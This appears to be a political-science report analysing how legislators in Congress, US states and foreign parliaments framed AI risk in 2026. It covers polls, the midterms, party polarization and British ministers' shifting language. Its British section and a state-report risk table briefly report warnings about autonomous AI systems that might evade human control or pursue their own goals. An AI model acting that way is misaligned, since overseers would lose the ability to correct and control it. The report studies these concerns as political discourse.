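Some writers saw the national results as a verdict on AI. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, wrote that voters had fought back against "tech oligarchs". Aronoff (2026), in *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?*, pointed to New Jersey's 2nd district, where Democrats unexpectedly beat the Republican Jeff Van Drew. Van Drew had broken with the president over AI risk in September, but that evidently didn't save his seat in a year when voters were angry about other things, probably including data centers.

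Polling suggests AI decided few votes. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told the webinar that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote". But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

The two answers conflict less than they seem to. Someone who voted against a Republican because of a higher power bill would probably tell a pollster that the issue was the cost of living, so the 1 percent figure may leave out much of the anger about data centers. Voters can also want an industry regulated without choosing a senator on that basis. The answer about a crackdown may matter more to an official deciding what to say, because it shows what an opponent could use in the next campaign.

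### Did boosters lose because they were boosters?

Newsweek made the most direct claim that voters punished enthusiasm for AI. Using its own ratings of every member of Congress, it found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the morning after the election were AI "boosters", and concluded that the members most in favor of accelerating AI were the most likely to lose. If that were true, every member who kept their seat would have a reason to change how they talk about AI.

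But 13 out of 15 means little unless we know what share of House Republicans were boosters to begin with, which Newsweek's article doesn't report. If the share was 70 percent and the losers were a random draw, the chance that at least 13 of the 15 would be boosters is about 13 percent. That chance depends heavily on the starting share.

| Share of House Republicans who were boosters | Chance of 13 or more boosters among 15 losers |
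|---|---|
| 60% | 3% |
| 70% | 13% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 90% | 82% |

Newsweek reported that Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 out of 5 on data centers, where 5 is the most enthusiastic. A majority of them probably already supported building data centers, but the average doesn't show whether that majority was 60 percent or 90 percent.

Other counts don't settle the question. In NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, a reporter tried to sort members by hand but found enough material to classify only 118 Republicans across both chambers, fewer than half of them. Members who talk about AI may also be more enthusiastic about it than those who don't.

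The Green Papers' *119th Congress (2025-2027)* lists 165 renominated Republican House incumbents. If 70 percent of them were boosters, 13 losses among about 115 boosters would be a defeat rate of 11 percent, compared with 4 percent (2 of about 50) for the others. Boosters would look almost three times as likely to lose, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

Newsweek's count was also early. Its 15 were fewer than half of the 35 voting House Republicans Democrats had beaten by December. Its Senate figures are unreliable as well. It describes two of five defeated Republican senators as 60 percent rather than 40, and one of the two boosters it names, Ashley Hinson of Iowa, was a House member running for an open Senate seat.

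Even a complete count would not separate the effect of supporting data centers from the effect of party. Republicans favored data centers much more than Democrats did, and no House Democrat lost to a Republican. Because voters turned against the president's party that year, members who favored data centers would have lost more often even if nobody had cared about the issue. A fair comparison has to be among Republicans in districts that Democrats could plausibly win, since Republicans in very safe seats were in little danger whatever they said about data centers.

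Comparing how far each Republican's vote share fell, rather than only who lost, would be better still because it would use every race, including those where a member lost five points over an unpopular position but kept the seat. Researchers could then check whether boosters fell further than other Republicans in similar districts with similar advertising. No one has published such an analysis.

Officials may change their language because of what they believe about voters, even if the belief is wrong. For example, a Republican who believes that his colleagues lost their seats because of data centers has reason to talk about power bills.

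### Who had to face the voters?

The Senate is the best place to compare members who faced voters with those who didn't, because only 35 of its 100 seats were on the ballot in 2026.

Most of the senators who stood out in September were not up for reelection in November. Bernie Sanders, Josh Hawley, Ruben Gallego and Ted Cruz won six-year terms in 2024, and Richard Blumenthal, Mark Kelly, John Kennedy and Chuck Schumer won theirs in 2022. Fear of losing their own seats can't explain why they spoke up about AI, which is probably the best evidence against Mike Johnson's suggestion that the alarm was about the election.

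This evidence isn't conclusive. A senator who isn't running may still speak to help colleagues who are, and Schumer badly wanted a majority. Kevin Cramer, who objected that Trump's dismissal of AI risk was unpopular, wouldn't face voters himself until 2030. These senators are also just the ones reporters quoted, not a representative sample. Mark Warner and Mike Rounds were up for reelection in 2026 and both talked about hackers, but both had worked on cybersecurity for years.

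In the post-election tracker *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, Amram (2026) counted 42 senators (42 percent) and 120 House members (28 percent) in the next Congress who had made statements that took catastrophic AI risk seriously. House members face election every two years and senators every six, so if facing voters were the main reason to talk about catastrophe, the House share should be higher.

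There are other reasons for the gap. Senators have more staff and get more requests for comment, so they have more chances to say something that counts. Claude did the first round of grading, and Amram then checked nearly all the senators but was less thorough with the House. His totals cover the members who will serve from January, including newly elected candidates but not those who lost. They don't separate senators who ran in 2026 from those who didn't, a comparison that would be useful and easy to add.

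Nobody has compared how House members in safe and competitive seats talk about AI risk, and the 2026 elections show that seats can be hard to classify. Richard Hudson of North Carolina, who led the House Republicans' campaign committee, lost his seat, one of several that Democrats hadn't expected to win, according to ABC News' *Here are some of the House seats that Democrats didn't expect* (2026). A researcher who looked only at the results would call the seat competitive, but Hudson may have believed it was safe for most of the year.

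The right measure is how much danger of losing his seat a member thought he was in when he spoke, and the closest record of that is forecasters' ratings from the same week. *Media Monitor* noted that the forecaster Sabato's Crystal Ball moved 11 House races toward the Democrats on September 29. Researchers could check whether the members in those races began to talk more about power bills afterward, compared with members whose ratings stayed the same. Eleven races are too few for a firm answer, but forecasters changed their ratings many times during the campaign, and researchers could combine those changes.

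Another test is to compare members' language before and after the November 3 election. If they used the everyday-harm frame mainly to win votes, they should have used it less afterward. Members kept talking about AI, as the December hearings with Nvidia's chief executive show, but no one has measured whether they changed how often they used each frame.

The weeks after the election also created an unusual comparison group of members who were still in office but no longer had to please voters. It included the defeated Republicans, who kept their seats until January 3, 2027, and about 30 House members who were retiring without seeking another office. If defeated Republicans stopped talking about power bills while re-elected Republicans from similar districts continued, that would suggest that the defeated members had raised the subject to please voters. Departing members make fewer statements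 of any kind, though, so the comparison would need to use the share of their AI statements in each frame, not the number.

Researchers would have to stop that comparison when the new Congress begins, because about a quarter of the House will be new. A change in how the House talks about AI in 2027 could come entirely from the new members.

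## Has AI risk become a party issue?

In 2026, three attempts to classify members of Congress by their positions on AI reached different conclusions. One found a clear split between the parties, another found that party made no difference to whether a member took human-level AI seriously, and a third found that the parties held similar positions on everything except data centers. These results conflict less than they seem to because each attempt measured something different.

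### Three maps of one Congress

In June a NOTUS reporter sorted members by hand, using their public statements and the bills they had proposed. The reporter usually labeled members "critical" if they wanted more safeguards or sounded skeptical of AI, "positive" if they wanted deregulation to advance AI, and "mixed" if they were in between. The reporter placed 256 members, although the party totals add up to 255. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were positive and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were critical. Fewer than 15 percent of each party were in the opposite group.

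Much of the evidence was about what government should do. Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, was an example of the positive view because he had argued for easier permits for AI infrastructure. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, was an example of the critical view because he wanted new rules to protect people's privacy from the executive branch. The result is therefore best read as a split over regulation. It doesn't show which dangers members believe in, since someone who fears extinction and someone who fears higher power bills could both count as critical.

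The January study that used language models to score members examined beliefs instead, and found that ideology made no difference to who took AGI seriously. It named 21 members who did: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and the independent Bernie Sanders. But they feared different things. The study described nine of the ten Democrats as at least somewhat worried about safety, compared with four of the ten Republicans, including one it described as only "maybe" worried. The other six Republicans and the Democrat Elissa Slotkin of Michigan worried mainly or only about the race with China. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that if the country fell behind China, all other risks would "seem tame by comparison".

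The result depends on one person's labels for only 21 people. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican the study placed on the China side, had also said that "maybe humankind would've been better off" without discovering AI. Someone else might have labeled that as worry about safety. Among all the members the study scored, concern about extinction looked mostly random, except that Democrats made up the majority of the most worried.

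Newsweek rated all 537 sitting members from 1 (skeptic) to 5 (booster) on five topics. Its *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) lists them as regulation, data centers and energy, jobs and the economy, safety and privacy, and national security. The party averages were close on every topic except data centers, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. On national security, Republicans averaged 4.4 and Democrats 3.9, according to *Media Monitor*. The Democratic average therefore differed by almost two points between those two topics, more than the parties differed on either one.

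| | Language models (January) | Hand sorting (June) | Scorecard (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it measured | Belief in AGI, fear of extinction, focus on China | General attitude, judged largely by views on regulation | Enthusiasm for AI on five topics |
| Members with usable evidence | About 380 | 256 | Rated all 537 |
| How it compared the parties | Individual scores against ideology | Share of each party in each group | Average score on each topic |
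| Party difference | None in belief in AGI; more Democrats among those most afraid of extinction | Large | Large only on data centers |

The way a study summarizes its scores can also create or hide a partisan divide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six of ten Democrats score 2.5 on a five-point scale and four score 3, while seven of ten Republicans score 3.5 and three score 3. The averages are 2.7 and 3.35, a gap of 0.65, which would look small on a scorecard. But if scores below 3 were labeled critical and scores above 3 positive, 60 percent of Democrats would be critical and 70 percent of Republicans positive, almost exactly the shares from the hand sorting.

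Newsweek also scored about 280 more members than the NOTUS reporter could place. If it gave middling scores to members who had said little, that would bring the party averages closer together. The NOTUS figures may instead overstate the gap between the parties, because members with strong views are more likely to have said something the reporter could classify.

Labels can also hide mixed positions. The morning after the election, Newsweek counted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio among the defeated "boosters". Nine days later it gave his score as 3.2, barely above the midpoint, and called him a leading Republican voice for checks on data centers. Both descriptions are defensible, since a senator can want more data centers and also want their owners to pay for the power. Many in Congress seem to want both. Data centers were the only topic that divided the parties on Newsweek's scorecard, but News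 From The States' *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck* (2026) described restrictions on them as a rare issue with huge support in both parties, after the House overwhelmingly passed a bill on who should bear their electricity costs.

### How Democrats asked to be described

Before publishing, the NOTUS reporter emailed every member to ask whether their label was right. Ten agreed to interviews and 38 sent statements. Democratic press aides also sent anxious messages, saying that "critical" was too simple and that their bosses had nuanced views. As a result, a dozen Democrats were no longer labeled "critical".

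Representative Dave Min of California was one of them. At the April roundtable on AI, he had warned of "a revolution". In June, after the email, his statement called AI "tremendous innovation that is exciting in so many ways", and then raised safety and the effects on workers. Min changed the order and emphasis for a different audience, without contradicting himself. He had been speaking to colleagues and AI executives at the roundtable, but the June statement was for a reporter who was about to publish a one-word description of him.

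The changes affected the study's main result. In the final version, nearly 60 percent of 134 Democrats were critical. Counting another dozen as critical would raise the share to almost 70 percent, about the same as the share of Republicans who were positive. On the public record, then, the parties were about equally united, and Democrats looked less united only after their offices replied. The final figures therefore partly measure how members wanted to appear, whereas a language model's classifications of old statements would not be affected by such replies.

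Hardly any Republicans complained, and the only Republican office that asked for a change said its boss was very positive about AI, not mixed. In June, Republicans evidently saw little risk in sounding keen on AI, while many Democrats saw a risk in sounding hostile to it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution pointed to the large sums that AI companies were putting into the election. Some Democrats also worried about China, and most of those interviewed said they wanted to protect consumers without stifling the companies. Other Democrats were comfortable with the backlash. Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine thought that saying "I'm pro-business" would not satisfy constituents who were losing their jobs.

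The same email would be worth sending again now that the midterms are over. Democrats attacked data centers during the campaign and won, so Republican aides may now be the ones asking for "mixed".

### What makes a new issue partisan?

Ten years ago, most members of Congress had no settled position on AI, and neither did the parties. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examines state legislatures between 2019 and 2022 and proposes four triggers that lead a new issue like this to divide along party lines.

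Legislators may define the problem in terms of an older dispute, as when a debate about software becomes one about racism. They may disagree over the policy tool, especially if it means more government. The participants can also set off a partisan reaction, since a civil rights group and a chamber of commerce each have allies in one party. The reaction also depends on which policy subsystem handles the issue, meaning the established set of committees, agencies, interest groups and experts that deal with a subject such as policing, schools or insurance. Each subsystem has its own long-running arguments.

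Because AI touches so many subjects, its advocates have some choice about which one to attach an issue to. Jacobson and colleagues call picking the subject that offers the best chance of success "subsystem shopping." A limit on facial recognition, for instance, could be a bill about policing, schools or privacy.

Three bipartisan bills described in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) suggest that something similar was happening in Congress in September 2026. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said her bill with Republican Jay Obernolte would put AI safety under the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it", instead of under the national security agencies. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose the Energy Department to test advanced models. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Department of Homeland Security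 order a shutdown. The sponsors may have picked the agency they thought most capable, but each choice would bring in different committees, experts and lobbyists.

### What 129 state legislators thought

Jacobson and colleagues also surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. They emailed 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2 percent. Those who reply to a survey on AI are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The sample resembled the full population in tenure and sex, but 65 percent of it was Republican, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators.

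| Share of state legislators who | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| preferred formal government regulation to softer oversight | 67% | 38% |
| thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits | 51% | 18% |
| thought the same of autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| thought the same of self-driving vehicles | 28% | 31% |

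With only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 18 points. Only the differences over regulation, policing and weapons are larger than that. A sample this small could also miss a real difference of ten points, so "no significant difference" on the other issues doesn't mean that the parties agreed.

Still, the contrast between the first two rows is the most useful result in the study. The same respondents nearly agreed across party lines that the risks were serious but disagreed about whether government should regulate formally. The gap on policing and weapons also suggests that members of both parties judge an AI tool partly by what they already think of the people who will use it.

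### A bill about bias becomes a bill about secrecy

The Idaho case illustrates the triggers. In 2019 Idaho became the first state to pass a law regulating AI tools that estimate whether it is safe to release a defendant before trial. The bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, and his allies first argued that the tools could bring racial bias into the courts, and the bill required proof that they were free of it. Representative Hartgen denied that such bias existed. A defense lawyer called the bill a "solution in search of a problem" because he thought cash bail was far more unfair than any algorithm.

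Chaney and his allies then stopped stressing bias and talked about secrecy instead. "We need to see inside the black box," he said. The bill narrowly got through committee, and legislators amended it to drop the requirement to prove the tools were fair. They kept public access to information about how the tools worked, with no exception for trade secrets. The bill then passed unanimously.

Jacobson and colleagues interpret this as a less partisan definition of the problem winning votes. That is plausible, but the remedy also became weaker at the same time. A legislator who disliked the original bill may have objected to the word "bias", to the cost and difficulty of proving its absence, or to both. A researcher could separate these explanations by studying a bill whose sponsors changed their argument but not the text.

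The head of a trade group for bail insurers was also central to drafting the Idaho bill. Those insurers stood to lose business if courts used the tools to release more people without bail. Republicans often listen to business, and here an established industry wanted AI regulated. Idaho's legislature had few Democrats, so the case is better evidence of how Republicans respond to different arguments than of cooperation between the parties.

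The study covers only bills that became law, so it leaves out any that failed because they caused a partisan fight. It also covers only the period before ChatGPT's release. It predicted that early agreement would fade as legislators moved from general worries to firm rules. That prediction has held up fairly well in Congress.

### Does Congress follow the president?

A party cue is a signal from leaders to members and voters about which position their side takes. The president's cues are the most prominent, and members of both parties told NOTUS that Donald Trump's mattered. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, said that Trump's hands-off approach "really set things back in Congress". Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, called the president's leadership on AI "critical".

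Trump's return to office can't have created the split over regulation, because Republican state legislators were already much less keen than Democrats on formal rules for AI when Jacobson and colleagues surveyed them during Joe Biden's presidency. Trump's first administration may have contributed by telling federal agencies in 2020 to avoid rules that needlessly hampered AI innovation. State legislators aren't members of Congress, but Congress was probably split in the same way. In his second term, Trump more likely strengthened a preference that many Republicans already had and made it politically riskier for the rest to disagree.

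His posts of September 14, 2026, which called talk of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", were a better test because the cue was new and blunt. Members who follow such cues should have repeated it. Instead, Raw Story reported that more than a dozen Republicans said they took the risks seriously. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) quotes John Thune, the Senate majority leader, as saying of the most advanced models, "Guardrails there make sense to me". Thune had worked on AI legislation with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar in the previous Congress, so he was keeping to an earlier view rather than following the cue.

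Most of the Republicans quoted that week stayed much closer to the president on the remedy. House Speaker Mike Johnson said of the companies that "they can self-police, they can self-regulate", and ruled out a moratorium because of China. Thom Tillis, who had rejected the word "hoax", still wanted the industry to first work out how to regulate itself, though he thought Congress could later write some of the results into law. Tillis was retiring and had little to fear from Trump, so his preference for letting industry lead was probably sincere. Several senators told Roll Call that they did not discuss AI regulation in depth at the party's policy lunch on September 15.

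Trump gave Republicans mixed cues on AI risk. His administration was split over whether to rein in AI, according to Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026), and he had signed an order adding some oversight of AI companies before the June survey. At the end of September, about two weeks after he mocked the danger in his "hoax" posts, AI executives signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" at a ceremony he hosted, and he called it "morally binding", according to *Media Monitor*. A Republican who wanted to follow him that month would have found it easier to copy his remedy, which was still voluntary promises, than his description of the problem, which had changed.

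In September, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official documents. The order also created, by accident, a cleaner way to measure how closely members of Congress follow his cues, because it doesn't bind them and the new term has no policy attached to it. If Republican members adopt the term and Democrats don't, the most likely reason is loyalty. Researchers could count how often each office uses it, then check whether the offices that adopted it fastest also repeat the president's position on regulation.

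### Republicans who break ranks

Hawley is the best-known exception. Newsweek scored him 2 out of 5, almost the same as Blumenthal's score, his usual Democratic partner. In February 2026 the two sponsored a bill to make data centers supply their own power. After the midterms, Hawley urged Senate Republicans to pass a moratorium on data centers before they lost their majority. His "populist push" against AI had exposed a rift with Trump, according to a Politico report summarized in Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump* (2026).

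Few Republicans had joined Hawley on the gravest risks. He and Blumenthal introduced their bill to test advanced AI in September 2025, and the American Institute of Physics page *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no other Republican sponsor. An earlier bill on extreme AI risks had two Republicans among its five sponsors, Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Romney has since retired. The two bills differ and the numbers are tiny, but they suggest that a party's language can change when one senator leaves.

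More officials sided with Hawley on data centers. Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas, whose seat was on the ballot in 2026, said in July that he would "certainly support" local moratoriums and that "people in Kansas are on fire". His score was 2.3. Marshall was responding to power bills and tax breaks, which are everyday harms, and he didn't need to take a view on whether AI might escape human control.

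Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that many other Republicans trusted the technology but distrusted the companies that make it. This helps to explain why the party is hard to classify. These members sound positive when asked about AI but critical when asked about OpenAI or Google, so a study that searches for only one kind of statement will miss the other.

Too many Democrats talk about China to treat them as exceptions. Newsweek gave Democrats an average score of 3.9 on national security, which would class the whole party as boosters if it were the only issue scored. *Media Monitor* reported that no issue did more than national security to drive support for a rapid AI buildout. Both parties talk about competition with China, but Republicans more often use it to argue against rules for American companies.

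### Frame or remedy?

Party predicts what elected officials want done about AI better than it predicts what they say is wrong with it. The most direct evidence is the state survey, in which the parties differed by 6 points on whether the risks are serious and by 29 points on formal regulation. A NOTUS interview with Representative Troy Downing, a Montana Republican, is consistent with this. He said that Democrats "tend to want a heavier hand in regulation" while he wanted a more permissive approach.

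Party does affect the frame, though. Among the few members who took AGI seriously, Democrats were more likely to fear extinction. Democrats were also more likely to describe data centers as a burden. Some remedies cross party lines, as Hawley's moratorium does. To measure party's effects on frame and remedy, researchers would have to code the two separately in each statement, then compare the remedies proposed by Republicans and Democrats who use the same frame. If the remedies still differ, party affects the remedy in a way that the frame doesn't explain. The three classifications can't support that comparison, because two of them combine statements with bills and the third doesn't score remedies.

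The new Democratic majorities may make talk of AI risk more partisan. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists inquiries that lawmakers have said they plan for 2027. Several categories concern the administration as much as the technology, including immigration enforcement, Elon Musk's companies and ties between the White House and industry. On November 23, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, promised to investigate Nvidia and a "corrupt abuse of power" by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. That inquiry may have good grounds, but corruption in a Republican administration is a highly partisan subject, and Republicans who worry about AI will find it harder to join in if doing so means accusing a member of the president's cabinet.

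## Do state legislatures and foreign parliaments show the same pattern?

If politicians in other countries changed how they talk about AI at about the same time as Congress did, American factors such as super PACs, midterm elections and Donald Trump's posts can't be the whole explanation. Politicians everywhere heard about the same AI models and the same break-ins, so that news alone can't explain why politicians in some countries sound more worried than those in others.

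### Speeches in 33 parliaments

Chueri and Törnberg made the widest comparison, collecting 1,514,950 speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan and Brazil. They ran a broad keyword search in many languages, then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to identify which speeches connected AI with work, whether the speaker saw a threat or an opportunity, and what the speaker wanted done.

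The researchers compared the model's labels with those of human coders. On 538 speeches, the model agreed with the lead coder 97.8 percent of the time about whether a speech concerned AI and work, with a kappa of 0.95. A second coder took 190 speeches, which the researchers had picked largely because they were hard, and kappa fell to 0.68. On threat and opportunity, the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was about 0.89 against each coder. These checks support the model's labels but are weaker evidence about the keyword search, which may have missed speakers who used unfamiliar words.

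Speeches that matched the keywords rose from 1.06 percent of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70 percent in the first four months of 2026. This is a rough count of speeches about AI, because some mentioned only automation or algorithms. The share of matching speeches that connected AI with work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Speeches connecting AI with work therefore roughly tripled as a share of all speeches, from about 0.2 to 0.6 percent, but remained rare.

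All the frames in this study concern work, so a speaker who warned that AI might kill everyone but didn't mention jobs would count toward the 1.70 percent and then drop out of the analysis. The data also end in the month Anthropic announced Mythos, before the summer's break-ins, so they can't show whether other parliaments reacted to those events as Congress did.

Party families talked about AI and work about equally often but said very different things. Of the radical-left speeches with a clear view, about nine in ten described AI as a threat to workers and fewer than one in three described it as an opportunity (a speech could do both). Liberal, conservative, Christian-democratic and radical-right parties called it an opportunity in 80 to 86 percent of such speeches and a threat in about a third. Greens called it a threat more often than an opportunity, and social democrats mentioned both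 at similar rates.

Radical-right politicians talked about AI much as other conservatives did, stressing competitiveness and national strength. This is surprising because earlier research found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties. By that standard, Senator Josh Hawley's campaign against data centers makes him unusual both in his own party and among nationalist politicians generally.

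Speakers who saw a threat mostly wanted regulation, while those who saw an opportunity overwhelmingly wanted investment. The parties therefore disagreed first about the problem, whereas the American state legislators whom Jacobson and colleagues surveyed disagreed mainly about the remedy. The subject may explain the difference. A conservative can easily call AI's "social and ethical risks" a major concern, but left and right have long argued about job losses. The threat speeches also raised very different concerns. Chueri and Törnberg found that just over half of the content was about lost jobs and income, but 15 percent was about falling behind in the AI economy, which is usually an argument for moving faster on AI.

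### In office and out of it

Governing parties were somewhat more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and to favor investment, even after Chueri and Törnberg allowed for party family, country and year. Opposition parties were more inclined to call AI a threat and to favor regulation. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that a government has to answer for growth and public services, so it has reason to present AI as useful and manageable.

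That is plausible, but the finding is a correlation. Parties that win office may already differ from losing parties of the same family, for instance by being friendlier to business. The mix of speakers may also matter, since ministers speak about AI as part of their job, while opposition members usually do so because something about it bothers them.

Parties that gained or lost power during the study period would better test whether holding office changes what politicians say. Britain's Labour Party entered government in July 2024, and the Democrats lost the White House in January 2025. The evidence would be much stronger if the same Labour members called AI a threat before July 2024 and an opportunity afterward, while members of parties that remained in government or in opposition didn't change how they described it.

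### Britain after Bletchley

The British government was talking about losing control of AI in 2023, when few American politicians were. That October Rishi Sunak, the Conservative prime minister, said that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, though he didn't think people should lose sleep over it. A week later he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", a phrase that covers both misuse and loss of control. Britain also set up an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models.

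Under Labour, the government moved toward the misuse frame and away from the ethics frame. It published an AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025 and renamed the institute the AI Security Institute on February 14. The announcement of the new name listed dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. *PM acknowledges ‘risks’ with increased use of AI in government* (Dunton, 2025) reported that in April Keir Starmer, then prime minister, told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who chair other committees, that the risks of using AI in government had to be balanced against "huge opportunities".

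Britain renamed the institute three days after J. D. Vance told the Paris summit that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety, and it may have chosen the new name partly with Washington in mind. But Labour had published its growth plan a week before Trump took office, so the larger change in emphasis wasn't a response to his administration. The institute's work seems to have changed less than its name, since the government still described it in 2026 as helping developers with both security and alignment.

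Members of the House of Lords, who don't face election, returned to the loss-of-control frame early. On January 8, 2026, three months before Mythos, the Conservative Lord Fairfax called the arrival of superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity", according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that reproduces Hansard, the official record of debates. He cited a warning from the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, about autonomous AI systems that might evade human control. Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, opened a debate on an international moratorium and thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, for its support. An advocacy group was therefore already helping at least one legislator before Mythos.

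Ministers used different language. Baroness Lloyd had told Hunt on January 26 that people still debated whether superintelligence was achievable, and her reply to his moratorium debate, in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), began with AI's "transformative potential". On February 3 Lord Leong, another minister, said that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030. He then turned to economic growth and said the government had met 38 of the 50 commitments in its action plan, according to Westminster Brief. All three speakers are Labour, so party can't explain the difference. Holding office might, although Hunt had chosen the subject and the ministers had to respond to it.

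### From "doomerism" to a "tipping point"

Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, is a useful case because he spoke before and after the summer's break-ins. In May 2026 he told the Commons that Britain had "seized the moment on AI" and would keep building "British sovereign strength" (Parallel Parliament, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2026). On September 7 he told Parliament that if AI's capabilities outran the techniques for controlling it, there could be "a significant risk to public safety and national security" (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). One of the incidents he described was at the AI Security Institute.

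His apparent conversion may partly reflect the difference between the two occasions. In May he answered a question about meetings with scientists, while officials probably drafted the September text, a written statement about AI incidents. He opened that statement with growth and scientific breakthroughs, and said existing security measures would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. On October 1 he complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and wanted a middle way between that and "boomerism", according to PoliticsHome's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

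Some legislators wanted much more. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan on September 4 to ask whether voluntary commitments by AI companies were still enough after the attack on Hugging Face. She also objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing a public research agency (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill by the MP Alex Sobel to ban superintelligence. The government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). When the Conservative Lord Goldsmith asked about international rules on superintelligence, the government's written answer of September 28 didn't use the word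 "superintelligence" and put AI's "enormous potential" before its "serious risks".

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that in early October the government still couldn't agree on which risks its rules should address. On November 30, Burnham told the Liaison Committee that humans had to remain in control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he warned that AI was advancing toward systems that "could build themselves without human control" and that the world was nearing "a dangerous tipping point". He wanted countries to agree on four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair.

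Starmer and Burnham led the same party and spoke to the same committee, 20 months apart. Part of the contrast comes from comparing two different people answering different questions, but Burnham himself described "a change in our posture". He gave three reasons, according to the transcript posted by Byrne (2026) in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The AI Security Institute had sent him a letter the day before, leaders of AI companies had told him that someone needed to intervene, and the national cyber agency had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

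Burnham's account of his own reasons isn't proof, and he had also promised in September to put AI at the top of Britain's agenda when it took over the G20 presidency. Still, the reasons are specific, and the institute's letter is public. In it, the institute said it believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might come only once it was under way (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). Burnham read the caveat about uncertainty to the committee, but his quotation in the press release says without qualification that the tipping point is approaching. Like Birkland's earthquake scientists, the institute was ready when politicians started to pay attention.

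Burnham's warning also shows that politicians in office don't always emphasize optimism about AI. He still talked about jobs, growth and medical research, as governing politicians tend to do, but he focused on the danger of losing control. He also didn't treat the subject as a Labour cause, and he credited Sunak, a Conservative, with founding the institute.

### Eighteen state reports

American states have produced less evidence about losing control of AI, partly because of their committees' goals. For *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) searched for official AI committees in all 50 states and found them in 31, 18 of which had published a report. Nearly all the reports date from 2023 to 2025. The researchers noted every risk each report mentioned, however briefly, and compared the results with 65 research documents in the AI Risk Repository, a catalog of more than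 700 risks.

| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI works less well for some groups of people | 17% | 50% |
| People can't see how AI reaches its results | 33% | 50% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

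The study's text gives 13 percent, not 16, for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. The right count is almost certainly three of 18 reports, or 16.7 percent, because no whole number of reports comes to 13 percent. With either figure, the gap is too large to be chance.

State committees mostly used the ethics frame for risk and the innovation frame for everything else. The researchers scored how deeply each report discussed benefits and risks in nine areas, including health and agriculture. For government services, the reports earned 83 percent of the possible points on benefits and 58 percent on risks. They mentioned no risks for agriculture.

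Research papers are a harsh standard for the state reports, because the repository includes only documents written to classify AI's risks, while many committees had orders to study how their state could use AI. The House task force's report of December 2024 is a fairer comparison, and it had no chapter on losing control of AI either. The state reports are too old to show whether legislators changed their language in 2026. They also don't always show what elected officials thought, because many contributors came from companies and universities. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from industry and three from civic groups.

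The state reports do show that politicians can fear falling behind without thinking of China. Arkansas wanted to stay "at the forefront of AI innovation", and California wanted businesses "to locate and hire here". New Jersey's committee warned that the learning curve was "too steep to allow delay". Narayan, who also didn't mention China, made a similar argument in September when he said that Britain shouldn't watch the next technological revolution "happen elsewhere".

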